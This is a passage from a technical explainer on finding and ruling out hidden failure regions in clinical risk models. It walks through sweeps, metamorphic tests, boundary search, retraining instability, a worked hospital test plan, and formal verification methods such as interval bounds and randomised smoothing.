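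Answers varied between runs even when the case and wording stayed the same. The set of missing drugs was the same in all three runs for 89% of cases with Grok, 82% with GPT-5.4, 81% with Gemini and 60% with DeepSeek. In five cases, DeepSeek gave a different answer in each run. These figures imply that two runs of the same case would disagree about 7% of the time with Grok, 12–13% with GPT-5.4 or Gemini, and 28% with DeepSeek. Someone who ran each of two wordings once on DeepSeek would therefore see the answer change in more than a quarter of cases even if the wording had no effect.

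## Why does ordinary validation miss these regions, and which tests find them?

Developers usually validate a model on a random sample of past cases held out of training. They compare its predictions with what happened and report an average, such as accuracy or AUROC. That average can be excellent even if the model is wrong about half the patients in some small group.

Suppose a failure region contains 0.1% of a hospital's patients, and half of the predictions there are wrong. Those errors lower the model's accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. In a test of 2,000 patients, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so nobody would notice the difference. The test may not include anyone from the region at all. With $p$ for the region's share of patients and $n$ for the size of the test set, the chance of missing it entirely is

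$$(1-p)^n$$

Here that comes to 13.5%. The hospital would need about 3,000 test patients for a 95% chance of including one from the region, and about 6,000 for the same chance of including one of the region's errors. Even then, the error would be hard to spot among roughly 600 others. If the hospital admits 50,000 patients a year, the model makes 25 wrong predictions in the region over that time.

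A larger test set solves only part of the problem. A jump is a difference in predictions between nearly identical cases, and a random sample contains few such pairs. Two patients with creatinine readings of 3.49 and 3.51 will usually also differ in age, blood pressure and many other ways, so a gap between their predicted risks doesn't look suspicious. An error can also go unnoticed because the recorded outcomes agree with it, as happened with the pneumonia patients with asthma. Testers therefore have to construct nearly identical cases.

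### Sweeps and grids

In a sweep, a tester takes one patient's record, changes one input in small steps and recalculates the prediction each time. Plotting the results gives an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. For example, the tester might raise creatinine from 0.5 to 10 mg/dL in steps of 0.1 and flag any step where the output changes too much.

Repeatedly halving the interval then shows whether a flagged change is a jump or a steep region, which may need different repairs. Suppose the log-odds rise by 0.6 between 3.4 and 3.6 mg/dL. The tester tries 3.5, keeps the half with the larger change and repeats. After ten halvings, the interval is 0.0002 mg/dL wide. The step model from the first section would still change by 0.6 across it, but the steep ramp between 3.49 and 3.51 would change by 0.006.

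Many developers plot only the average curve for all patients, which can hide jumps. If the risk jumps up at 3.5 for half the patients and down by the same amount for the other half, the average curve shows no jump. Sweeps can also step over a narrow spike. The model that learned to treat an oxygen ratio of 323.6 as a sign of health would pass a sweep in steps of 10, because no step lands on 323.6. Testers should add fill-in values, bin edges and round numbers to the sweep. For a tree ensemble, software can list every threshold in the model, and the tester can test a value on each side of each one.

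Some jumps appear only when two inputs change together. Suppose a model adds 0.6 log-odds when both creatinine is above 3.5 and potassium is above 5.5. For a patient with creatinine 3.4 and potassium 5.4, sweeping either input alone misses the jump, because the other stays below its threshold. A grid that varies both would find it.

The number of predictions a grid needs grows quickly as more inputs are varied together. With 50 values per input, one pair takes 2,500 predictions per patient. A model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs, which take 475,000 predictions, and covering every group of three would take over 142 million. Clinicians can limit the grids to pairs that plausibly interact, but they may then miss a jump that depends on an unexpected pair.

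### Keeping the altered patients realistic

A long sweep can create patients who couldn't exist. Software calculates eGFR from creatinine, so raising creatinine from 1 to 6 while leaving eGFR at 90 produces contradictory records. A jump in the model's output on those records may never affect anyone. Testers should recalculate every derived value at each step.

Testers also need to vary inputs together when they normally change together. Suppose urea nitrogen in a hospital's patients is on average 12 mg/dL higher for every extra 1 mg/dL of creatinine. A sweep of creatinine from 2 to 4 mg/dL should then raise urea nitrogen by 24 mg/dL. If the model's output jumps, the tester can repeat the sweep with one of the two inputs held fixed to see which caused the jump.

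For images, where thousands of pixels must change together, testers can use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic examples. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) describes searching within such a model for inputs to which a classifier assigns almost equal probabilities for two classes. Dobslaw and Feldt (2024), in *Automated Boundary Identification for Machine Learning Classifiers*, object to an earlier method of this kind because it requires extra resources and assumes that the training data represent all future inputs. The tests could therefore also leave out patients unlike any in the training data.

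Holding the other inputs fixed is more realistic when the change is small. A measurement error in creatinine, for example, doesn't affect the patient's potassium. Impossible records also deserve their own test, because unit mistakes and typing errors produce them. The system should reject these records rather than return an ordinary-looking risk.

### Near pairs and tolerances

A tester creates near pairs by copying each real record several times and adding random measurement error to every laboratory value. At a creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL, the error has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so with the step model, a patient at 3.42 would cross the threshold in about one copy in five. Because the test starts from real patients, it estimates how often noise would change an action in practice, which a sweep can't do. However, it can miss a jump if none of the sampled patients is close to it.

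Before running any of these tests, the team has to decide how far the inputs may move, how much the output may change in response, and how many violations to accept. The laboratory's precision determines the input tolerance. The output tolerance should be the smallest change that would make a clinician act differently. If the team sets it after seeing a jump from 11.9% to 19.8%, they may be tempted to choose 10 percentage points, which would allow that jump.

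Percentage points can also be a misleading unit. If doctors act at a risk of 2%, a tolerance of five points lets a patient's predicted risk change from 1% to 5% without counting as a violation. At a risk of 50%, a five-point change may not matter. A tolerance in log-odds adjusts for this, but the team should still check how large a change in risk it allows at the alert threshold.

### Metamorphic tests

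In a metamorphic test, a tester alters a record in a way that should have a known effect on the output. This works even when nobody knows the correct output for either version. It is particularly useful for checking encodings:

| Change to the record | Expected result | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine in µmol/L instead of mg/dL | Same score | Missing unit conversion |
| All dates moved by four weeks | Same score | Dependence on the calendar |
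| Heart rate stored under a new item code | Same score | Unrecognised code treated as a missing value |
| Normal potassium result deleted | Change within an agreed limit | Fill-in value with a misleading learned risk |

Shifting the dates by whole weeks preserves the hour and the day of the week, which the model may have good reason to use. Even in the unit-conversion test, rounding can move a value into a different bin. A creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL is 309 µmol/L to the nearest whole number, but 309 converts back to 3.4955. If a model's top bin starts at 3.5, the two versions of the record fall into different bins.

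Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, propose 12 relations for intensive care models, each based on a guideline or clinical consensus. One is that predicted mortality shouldn't fall when a patient's lactate rises above 4 mmol/L. If $x'$ is the altered record and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance, such a relation requires

$$f(x') \ge f(x) - \varepsilon$$

They fixed the tolerance at 0.01 for relations like this and at 0.05 for changes that shouldn't affect the output. A filter removes altered records with physiologically impossible values, but it checks each value separately, so it can't detect contradictions between them. For example, one relation raises the SOFA score by two points, but SOFA depends partly on creatinine. If a model receives both and only SOFA changes, the record may be inconsistent.

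Wu and colleagues plan to check the relations against patient data and have intensive care doctors review them. So far they have run only a pilot on a public heart disease dataset of 303 patients, using 61 for testing. All three models had AUROCs from 0.849 to 0.900 but often violated the five relations tested. ST depression, in the fourth row of results, is a sign on a heart tracing that the heart may not be getting enough blood.

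| Change | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age up 5 years | 0% | 33% | 39% |
| Blood pressure up 15 mmHg | 67% | 31% | 49% |
| Cholesterol up 30 mg/dL | 80% | 46% | 30% |
| ST depression up 1 | 87% | 77% | 77% |
| Sex swapped | 87% | 64% | 28% |

The last relation is questionable, because heart disease risk does differ between men and women. The ST depression result is stranger, since all three models treated a warning sign as reassuring. Reversed labels could explain this. The original dataset records disease in 139 of the 303 patients, or 46%, but Wu and colleagues report 54.5%, which is close to the 54% without disease. If they used a copy with reversed labels, their models were predicting the absence of disease, and a lower output for a worse reading would be correct. AUROC can't reveal this mistake, because it stays the same when the training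 and test labels are both reversed. The metamorphic test would then have found a real fault in the data rather than in the models.

Wu and colleagues also deliberately reversed the sign of blood pressure in the training and test data and retrained the models. AUROC changed by at most 0.007. It would be expected to change little, since a logistic regression trained on reversed values learns the opposite weight and gives every patient the same risk as before. The fault would cause harm only if later records arrived with the normal sign. The violation rate for blood pressure fell from between 31% and 67% to zero, but only because the filter rejected every altered record for having an impossible value, such as −115. A simple range check would have detected the same fault.

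Tests that check only the direction of a change miss some jumps. The step model satisfies the rule that risk shouldn't fall as creatinine rises, even though its predicted risk jumps at 3.5. To catch that jump, a tester also needs to limit the size of the change.

### Searching for boundaries and large changes

Software testers have long checked programs on both sides of a boundary, such as the last valid date and the day after it. Dobslaw, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020), in *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*, distinguish the boundaries a program should have from those it actually has. They call methods that help find the actual ones "boundary value exploration". In the date library of the programming language Julia, they found that the library accepted the day after its official maximum date. When they entered the maximum date with the year increased by one, the library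 produced a date with day 28 instead of 31 and gave no error.

To automate the search, Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, proposed a measure called the program derivative. For a program $P$ and inputs $a$ and $b$, it divides the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs:

$$\frac{d_o(P(a), P(b))}{d_i(a,b)}$$

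The tester chooses both distances, so the outputs don't have to be numbers. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (Dobslaw, Feldt and Gomes de Oliveira Neto, 2022) uses the difference in the length of the output text. One of its test programs turns a number of bytes into a label. The program gives "10.0 MB" for 9,950,001 and should give "9.9 MB" for 9,949,999, so the label changes by one character while the input changes by two, and the ratio is 0.5. This measure is quick to calculate, but it misses changes between labels of the same length, such as "2.1 kB" and "2.2 kB".

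For a risk score, ranking pairs by this ratio can favour trivial jumps. A jump of 0.001 log-odds between readings 0.00001 mg/dL apart gives a ratio of 100, while the step model's jump of 0.6 between 3.49 and 3.51 gives only 30. It is better to search for the largest change in output between two inputs that are within measurement error of each other.

*Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu and Bayley, 2021) brought boundary exploration to machine learning. Dobslaw and Feldt's 2024 method starts with two training cases that a classifier puts in different classes. An evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the best results, moves the cases closer together while keeping them in different classes. It stops when the difference in each input is less than a thousandth of that input's range. For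 creatinine readings from 0.5 to 15 mg/dL, that limit would be about 0.015 mg/dL, well below measurement error. The method repeats this from other starting points and keeps 10 or 20 pairs spread widely along the boundary.

The method found boundary pairs in all seven datasets, and each search usually took milliseconds. But the researchers tested only single decision trees and left out categorical inputs with no natural order. A clinician or engineer also has to judge whether a boundary is in the right place, because the method doesn't determine that.

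For a neural network, a search can follow the gradient, which shows how fast the output changes with each input. The program moves the inputs a little in the direction that raises the score fastest, brings them back if they exceed the tolerance, and repeats. The search needs many starting points because it can get stuck at a small peak. A tree ensemble has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so testers need a black-box search, which tries different inputs and compares only the model's outputs.

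A search for the worst case can make a model look more fragile than it is in use. Suppose a smooth model has 20 inputs, and an error of one standard deviation in each changes the log-odds by 0.03. If the errors are independent, together they typically change the log-odds by about 0.13. A search can choose errors that all move the log-odds the same way, for a total change of 0.6. That equals the jump in the step model, but the errors would almost never line up this way by chance. Moving the two records ten times closer together distinguishes the models, because the smooth model's change shrinks to 0.06 and the step model's jump stays at 0.6.

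*Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) similarly distinguishes testing from adversarial attack, the search for tiny changes that fool a model. It compared 10,000 inputs generated by a search method with 10,000 generated by a standard attack program. The comparison measured how varied the failures were, how closely the inputs resembled real data, and how much retraining on them improved the model. The paper concluded that inputs optimised for an attack don't necessarily make good tests.

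### Reporting results by distance from a threshold

Developers can also learn more from ordinary test results by grouping patients by their distance from a threshold. Suppose a model makes errors on 520 of 10,000 patients, an error rate of 5.2%. If 200 of those 10,000 patients have creatinine readings within 0.25 mg/dL of 3.5, and 30 of the errors are among them, the error rate near the threshold is 15%, compared with 5% elsewhere. With only 200 patients in that group, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 21%, so a report should include the number of patients as well as the percentage.

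Developers need to measure distance from input thresholds as well as from the alert threshold. A patient with a creatinine of 3.49 and a predicted risk of 11.9% is far from the 15% alert threshold but very close to 3.5, where the predicted risk jumps enough to trigger an alert. Grouping patients only by predicted risk would class this patient as safe. Grouping them by creatinine would reveal the problem, but only if someone already suspects that 3.5 matters. Sweeps and boundary searches can identify candidate thresholds to check.

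### When retraining changes the answer

A patient's predicted risk can also change when developers retrain the model, even if the patient's inputs stay the same. This instability is a separate problem from a jump, since a smooth model can give the same patient very different risks after retraining, while a model with a large jump can barely change when retrained.

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend measuring the instability with a bootstrap. Developers draw a random sample of the same size as the original data, with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. They repeat the whole model-building process on that sample, then use the new model to predict risks for the original patients. Riley and Collins suggest at least 200 repetitions. For patient $i$, with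 an original risk of $\hat p_i$ and a risk of $\hat p_{bi}$ from refitted model $b$, the average difference over $B$ models is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} |\hat p_{bi} - \hat p_i|$$

They applied this to GUSTO-I, a trial with data on 40,830 heart attack patients, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) used the same data in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*. The table shows some of the results. The lasso is a form of regression that shrinks weights and can drop inputs.

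| Source | Model | Patients used to build it | Average difference (percentage points) | Example of an original risk and its range after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riley and colleagues | Lasso | 40,830 | 0.28 | 20%: 15–25% |
| Riley and colleagues | Lasso | 500 | 2.3 | 20%: about 0–80% |
| Riley and Collins | Logistic regression | 300 | 3 | 50%: 10–80% |
| Riley and Collins | Lasso | 752 | 1.9 | 40%: about 20–60% |
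| Riley and Collins | Random forest, default settings | 752 | 4.7 | 10%: 0–50% |

Limiting the forest's trees to a depth of three reduced its average difference to 1.9 points, the same as the lasso's. The instability barely showed in the AUROC, which was 0.82 for the lasso built on 500 patients and 0.80 for the one built on all 40,830. When Riley and colleagues refitted the smaller model, 95% of the AUROCs were between 0.77 and 0.82, even though individual patients' predicted risks varied greatly.

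Instability matters most when it changes a decision. With an action threshold of 10%, some patients whose original predicted risk was 20% had a 15–20% chance of falling below the threshold when the model was refitted using the smaller dataset. With the full dataset, only patients very close to 10% were likely to cross the threshold.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, separated two causes of this variation. A model can change because it was trained on different patients, or because training involves random choices, such as a neural network's starting weights. A number called the seed determines those choices. They trained each model 100 times on different samples, then 100 times on the same sample with different seeds. For each patient, they measured the width of the range containing the middle 95% of predicted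 risks.

They began with simulated patients, whose true risks they knew. For those with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the average widths were:

| Model | Training patients | Different samples | Same sample, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 500 | 26 points | 0 points |
| Two-layer neural network | 500 | 49 points | 14 points |
| Logistic regression | 5,000 | 8 points | 0 points |
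| Two-layer neural network | 5,000 | 15 points | 9 points |

The logistic regression does not vary between seeds because its fitting method involves no random choices. Miller and Blume describe the effect of seeds on neural networks as comparable to that of new samples. In these results, the seed effect was less than a third as large as the sampling effect with 500 patients and about 60% as large with 5,000, so more data reduced the sampling effect much more than the seed effect.

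They then repeated the experiment with GUSTO-I, using 10,000 patients for testing. Again, the neural networks' predictions varied more than those of logistic regression, especially for patients at high risk. Much of this variation didn't affect decisions, because these patients' predicted risks stayed well above the threshold of around 7%.

Miller and Blume measure how often decisions change by comparing every pair of refitted models. If 20 of 100 models put a patient below the threshold and 80 put them above it, 32% of the pairs disagree. Riley and Collins compare each refitted model with the original, so if the original put the patient above the threshold, their figure would be 20%. Because the same variation produces different figures, a report should state which comparison it uses.

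Changing the type of model can change a patient's predicted risk too. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, built five models from the same data on 6,087 people with a suspected deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg), 1,146 of whom had one. The AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.84, but for one patient the predicted risks were 0% with a random forest, 1.1% with logistic regression, 1.2% with a neural network, 2.8% with ridge regression and 10% with a support vector machine. At the study's 2% threshold, the choice of model would determine whether this patient counted as likely to have a clot.

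For another patient, the five models' risk estimates ranged from 3% to 37%, all above the 2% threshold. Differences near 2% affected decisions more. Logistic regression and the neural network both had an AUROC of 0.84, but logistic regression identified 98% of the clots and the network only 82%, so the network missed about 180 more. The network correctly cleared 75% of people without a clot, compared with 31% for logistic regression. Yusufujiang and colleagues call the network well calibrated, yet about 5% of the people it put below 2% had a clot. Either its estimates were too low in that range or the published figures used a different threshold.

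All five models also received a yes-or-no result from a D-dimer test, which detects fragments of dissolved clots. A clot was present in 35% of patients with a positive result and 3% of those with a negative one. The encoding therefore creates a jump at the laboratory's cut-off, and retraining can't remove it.

Refitting can help developers find the cause of a jump. They sweep the same patients through each refitted model and record the size and position of the largest change. If 190 of 200 models jump by about 0.6 log-odds close to a creatinine of 3.5, the cause is probably in the data or the encoding. If only a few models jump there, or the jump moves around, it is probably an accident of the training sample. This was true of the best age for dividing liver patients into young and old, which moved between 52 and 65 in an earlier example. Refitting with new seeds on the same data then shows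 whether random choices in training alone can move the jump.

Developers should compare the individual curves, not their average. If the jump is at 3.3 in some models and 3.7 in others, the average rises gradually, but whichever model the hospital installs still jumps. Each refit must also repeat the encoding and fill in missing values again, because both steps can create jumps. A jump that appears in every refit may still be wrong, because the training data may reflect when doctors start treatment. The likelihood test for steps described earlier can measure how strongly the outcomes support the jump, but it can't identify the cause.

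### A test plan for a deterioration alert

Suppose a hospital wants to install a tree ensemble that predicts, from 20 inputs, whether a patient will deteriorate within 24 hours. The system will send an alert at a predicted risk of 15%. Before anyone sees the model's test results, clinicians, laboratory staff and developers agree on the tolerances. Two records count as near if each measurement differs by no more than two standard deviations of its analytical error, which is 0.2 mg/dL for a creatinine of 3.5. The model's outputs for near records may differ by up to 0.25 log-odds, which would change a predicted risk of 15% to 12.1% or 18.5%.

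The hospital then draws 3,000 recent patients at random, none of whom the developers used in training. That gives it a 95% chance of including someone from any given region that holds 0.1% of patients. The tests and pass criteria are:

| Test | Procedure | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Change units, dates and code versions in all 3,000 records | No change in score beyond rounding error |
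| Missing values | Delete one normal result at a time | No change above 0.25 unless clinicians approved the reason in advance |
| Sweeps | Vary each of the 20 inputs in about 100 steps, recalculating derived values | No unexplained change above 0.25 between near records |
| Grids | Vary ten pairs of inputs chosen by clinicians, for 300 patients | Same as for sweeps |
| Search | Look for the largest change between near records, starting from 300 patients | No unexplained change that stays above 0.25 when the records are ten times closer |
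| Near pairs | Make 20 copies of each record with random measurement error | Alert status changes for no more than 18 of 2,700 patients whose risk is outside 12.1–18.5% |
| Outcomes | Compare predicted and actual deterioration on both sides of every flagged jump, with 300 patients a side | Outcomes consistent with the predictions on each side |
| Refits | Build the model 200 more times and repeat the sweeps | A recorded cause for every jump that appears in at least 80% of refits, and retraining to remove the rest |

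The sweeps take about 6 million predictions, which is practical for a tree ensemble. The limit of 18 in the near-pair test assumes that 300 of the 3,000 patients fall inside the borderline band. A result within that limit gives 95% confidence that ordinary noise would change the alert for fewer than 1% of the other patients. Some changes are unavoidable inside the band, so the hospital reports them separately and a nurse reviews them. If none of the 3,000 records fails an encoding test, the true failure rate is probably below 0.1%, but it may not be zero. Ruling out failure on every possible input would require formal verification, which the next section covers.

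A model that predicted the same risk for every patient would pass nearly all of these tests, so the hospital also needs the tests for missed deterioration described in a later section.

Suppose the hospital puts the step model through this plan. The sweeps flag a change of 0.6 at a creatinine of 3.5, and 188 of the 200 refits show the same jump, so it isn't an accident of training. The hospital then looks up past patients who resembled the earlier example in every other respect. For these patients, the model predicts a risk of 11.9% just below the threshold and 19.8% just above it. In fact, 48 of 300 patients just below 3.5 deteriorated (16.0%), compared with 50 of 300 just above it (16.7%). Allowing for chance, the true difference could be from about −5 to +7 percentage points, which excludes the model's predicted difference of 7.9.

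The model therefore fails, and its error is more dangerous just below the jump at 3.5. Patients there had a risk of about 16%, enough for an alert, but the model estimated 11.9% and sent none. After the developers repair the model, the hospital repeats the plan with 3,000 new patients, because a repair made to pass on the original patients might not work for others.

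## What can be proved about the inputs no test has tried?

A model that makes no errors in a test on 3,000 patients could still fail on about one patient in 1,000. Formal verification can rule out such failures for some models by proving that a property holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs that no hospital has recorded. A program called a verifier treats the model as a formula and searches for an input that breaks the property. It either finds one, proves that none exists or runs out of time.

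### Local and global properties

To rule out harmful jumps, a verifier has to show that near cases always get similar outputs. With $D$ for the set of possible patients, the property is

$$\forall x, x' \in D: \quad d(x,x') \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x)-f(x')| \le \varepsilon$$

In the hospital's test plan, $\delta$ was 0.2 mg/dL for a creatinine of 3.5 and $\varepsilon$ was 0.25 log-odds. The property is global because both patients can be anywhere in $D$. A local property fixes $x$ at one recorded patient and varies only $x'$. The step model jumps by 0.6 at 3.5, so it satisfies the local property for a patient at 3.0 but not for one at 3.4, and therefore fails the global property.

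Most verification research concerns local properties, which are easier to check than global ones. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* that a local check only has to search near one case, while a global check has to search the entire input space. But a hospital that proves a local property for 3,000 patients still has no guarantee that it holds for the next one.

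### Two trees worked by hand

A tree ensemble divides its input space into boxes and gives the same output everywhere inside each one, so a verifier has a finite number of boxes to check. Suppose tree A adds nothing to the log-odds when creatinine is 3.5 or lower. Above that it adds 0.2, or 0.5 if potassium is also above 5.5. Tree B adds nothing when creatinine is 3.2 or lower. Above that it adds 0.1, or 0.3 if potassium is also above 5.0.

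Each tree has three leaves, which makes nine pairs. Three of the pairs are impossible, because no patient has a creatinine that is both above 3.5 and below 3.2, or a potassium that is both above 5.5 and below 5.0. The other six pairs cover every patient:

| Creatinine | Potassium | Tree A | Tree B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 3.2 | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.2 to 3.5 | up to 5.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
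| 3.2 to 3.5 | above 5.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| above 3.5 | up to 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| above 3.5 | 5.0 to 5.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| above 3.5 | above 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If creatinine changes by up to 0.2 while potassium stays the same, the total can change by more than 0.25 in two places. It rises by 0.3 at a creatinine of 3.2 if potassium is above 5.0, and by 0.5 at 3.5 if potassium is above 5.5. Because the table covers all patients, this proves that no such change is larger than 0.5.

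A quicker method would add the largest change in each tree, 0.5 and 0.3, to get a bound of 0.8 on the total change. That bound is correct but too high, since a change of 0.2 can't cross both 3.2 and 3.5. If the hospital's limit were 0.6, the quicker method would fail to prove a property that holds.

### From two trees to hundreds

The table grows too fast for this method to work on large ensembles. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations of leaves. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that trees can encode logic puzzles, so no method is likely to be fast on every ensemble. Each tree stands for one clause, such as "A or not B or C", and outputs a large negative number if the clause is false and 1 otherwise. The total is positive only for an input that makes every clause true. A verifier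 that was fast on all ensembles could solve all such puzzles quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

Kantchelian and colleagues instead turned the question into a constraint problem for a general-purpose solver. Each comparison becomes a variable that is 1 if the comparison is true and 0 if it is false, and each leaf becomes a variable that is 1 if the input reaches it and 0 otherwise. In the two-tree example, let $p_1$ stand for "creatinine is at most 3.2" and $p_2$ for "creatinine is at most 3.5". The constraint $p_1 \le p_2$ excludes impossible readings. Other constraints set exactly one leaf in each tree to 1 and require it to agree with the comparisons. The solver then finds the smallest change to a given input that alters the model's answer. In their test on handwritten digits, tree ensembles were about as accurate as the other models, which included a neural network, but smaller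 changes were enough to make them misclassify a digit.

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) made the search faster by using a fact about boxes. If every two boxes in a group overlap, then all of them share a common region. A verifier can therefore compare leaves in pairs and look for sets of one leaf per tree in which every pair overlaps. For large ensembles, the method calculates a guaranteed safe distance that may be smaller than the true one, and it can improve this figure if given more time. On an ensemble of 200 trees for handwritten digits, it took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for the constraint solver. It proved that 78% of the test images would keep their correct label if every pixel changed by up to 0.2. The ensemble had been trained to be robust, so an ordinary one would probably do worse.

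The time needed for an exact answer depends on the number of input features as well as the number of trees. For $K$ trees with $n$ leaves each and $d$ features, it grows at most in proportion to $n^K$ or $(2Kn)^d$, whichever is smaller. With a hundred trees of eight leaves, $(2Kn)^d$ is about 2.6 million for two features and $10^{64}$ for 20. These are worst cases, and real ensembles are often much easier to verify. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) also notes that the method proves only local properties, because it considers only the neighbourhood of one example.

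Recent work has turned to global properties for chosen inputs. Naik and colleagues call an ensemble sensitive to a set of inputs if two cases that differ only in those inputs, and only by a limited amount, can get outputs that differ by more than a stated gap. They describe two earlier tools that search for one such pair, one of which also handles models with several classes and looks for pairs that resemble real data. But a single pair doesn't show whether the problem affects a small part of the input space or most of it, so they count the regions where such pairs exist.

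In the two-tree example, the four thresholds divide the chart of creatinine against potassium into nine cells. If creatinine may cross one threshold and the limit is 0.25, five of the nine cells are sensitive. For larger models, the tool estimates the number of sensitive cells to within an error and at a confidence level that the user sets. Naik and colleagues ran it on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees, each three to six levels deep, and report that it was about ten times faster than general counting software.

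A hospital would need to interpret such a count carefully, because it gives a cell with no patients the same weight as one with thousands. Their tool also measures distance by the number of thresholds crossed, so a change that crosses two thresholds has a distance of 2 whether the thresholds are 0.02 or 4 mg/dL apart.

### Interval bounds and branching

A neural network has no boxes to list, but a verifier can pass a whole range of inputs through it at once. The ramp model from the first section, which adds 0.6 log-odds evenly between 2.9 and 4.1 mg/dL, is a network with two ReLU units:

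$$0.5\max(0, x-2.9) - 0.5\max(0, x-4.1)$$

A patient's measured level is 4.1, but the true level could be anywhere from 3.9 to 4.3. The first unit then lies between 1.0 and 1.4, and the second between 0 and 0.2. Interval bounds combine the lowest value of the first unit with the highest value of the second to get a minimum output of 0.4, and the maximum is 0.7. These bounds allow the output to vary by 0.3, so they can't prove that it varies by at most 0.25, even though it actually varies by only 0.1.

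Branching splits the range and bounds each part separately:

| Creatinine | First unit | Second unit | Bounds on output | True output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 to 4.3 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 3.9 to 4.1 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 4.1 to 4.3 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.6 |

Together, the two halves limit the output to between 0.5 and 0.7, so the proof now succeeds. The bounds for the upper half are still loose because they don't account for the two units rising together. A verifier that represents each unit as a formula in $x$ instead of a pair of numbers finds that the two rises cancel and the output is exactly 0.6.

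The best current tools combine such formulas with branching and run on graphics processors. Branching takes the most computation, because each ReLU that could be either on or off may double the number of cases. With 300 such ReLUs, there could in principle be $2^{300}$ cases.

Checking a global property requires two copies of the network, one for each patient, and a constraint that keeps the two inputs close. Earlier versions of the standard file format for these problems couldn't express this, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version can.

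### Collision avoidance and the size of networks

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft whether and how to turn to avoid another one. Each network has 300 ReLU units, about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Researchers have written ten safety properties for these networks. One requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

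Checking four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each makes 186 problems. When researchers first tried them in 2017, some checks took days and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

Even a full set of proofs about the individual networks wouldn't cover the whole system. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude, which is divided into nine steps. As that time runs down, the system switches from one network to the next, and the advisory could jump at the switch even if the proofs for both networks hold. Ruling this out would require verifying neighbouring networks as a pair.

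The competition's main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It left only 209 unsolved, so it must have solved at least 191 of the 400 problems on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but Ladner and colleagues list it as a challenge, and its inclusion doesn't mean that any tool solved its problems.

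Those image problems are local and usually allow only tiny changes to each pixel. Some remain hard even for networks trained to make proofs easier. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six such classifiers, with 10,000 images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on 5% of the images overall and on 14.3% for the worst network. That network classified 85.4% of images correctly, and the verifier proved that 60.3% of all images would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. The true figure could be as high as 74.6% if every image that timed out would also stay correct.

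### Randomised smoothing

For models that are too large or irregular for these methods, randomised smoothing offers a weaker guarantee. Software adds bell-shaped random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a patient's inputs many times, runs the model on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. This works with any classifier, including a tree ensemble, because it uses only the outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if there are two possible answers and the winner has probability $p$, the result can't change unless the inputs move by at least

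$$\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 84.1% becomes 1.

Suppose a model sends an alert when creatinine exceeds 3.5 mg/dL, the patient is at 3.3 and $\sigma$ is 0.2. The noise pushes the reading above 3.5 in 15.9% of copies, and the model outputs "no alert" for the other 84.1%. The guaranteed distance is 0.2 mg/dL, exactly the distance to the threshold.

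In practice, $p$ has to be estimated from a sample. If 841 of 1,000 noisy copies give no alert, then $p$ is at least about 80%, with 99.9% confidence, which reduces the guaranteed distance to 0.17. The 99.9% refers to the chance that random sampling produces a valid guarantee, not the share of nearby inputs that are safe. A valid guarantee covers every input within the distance, but a hospital that calculated guarantees for 3,000 patients should expect up to three to be invalid.

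The guarantee also covers only the majority vote, so the hospital has to base its alerts on that vote instead of the original model's output. The vote still switches from no to yes at 3.5, even though the share of copies that trigger an alert rises gradually, from 48% at 3.49 to 52% at 3.51.

### Rounding and faulty verifiers

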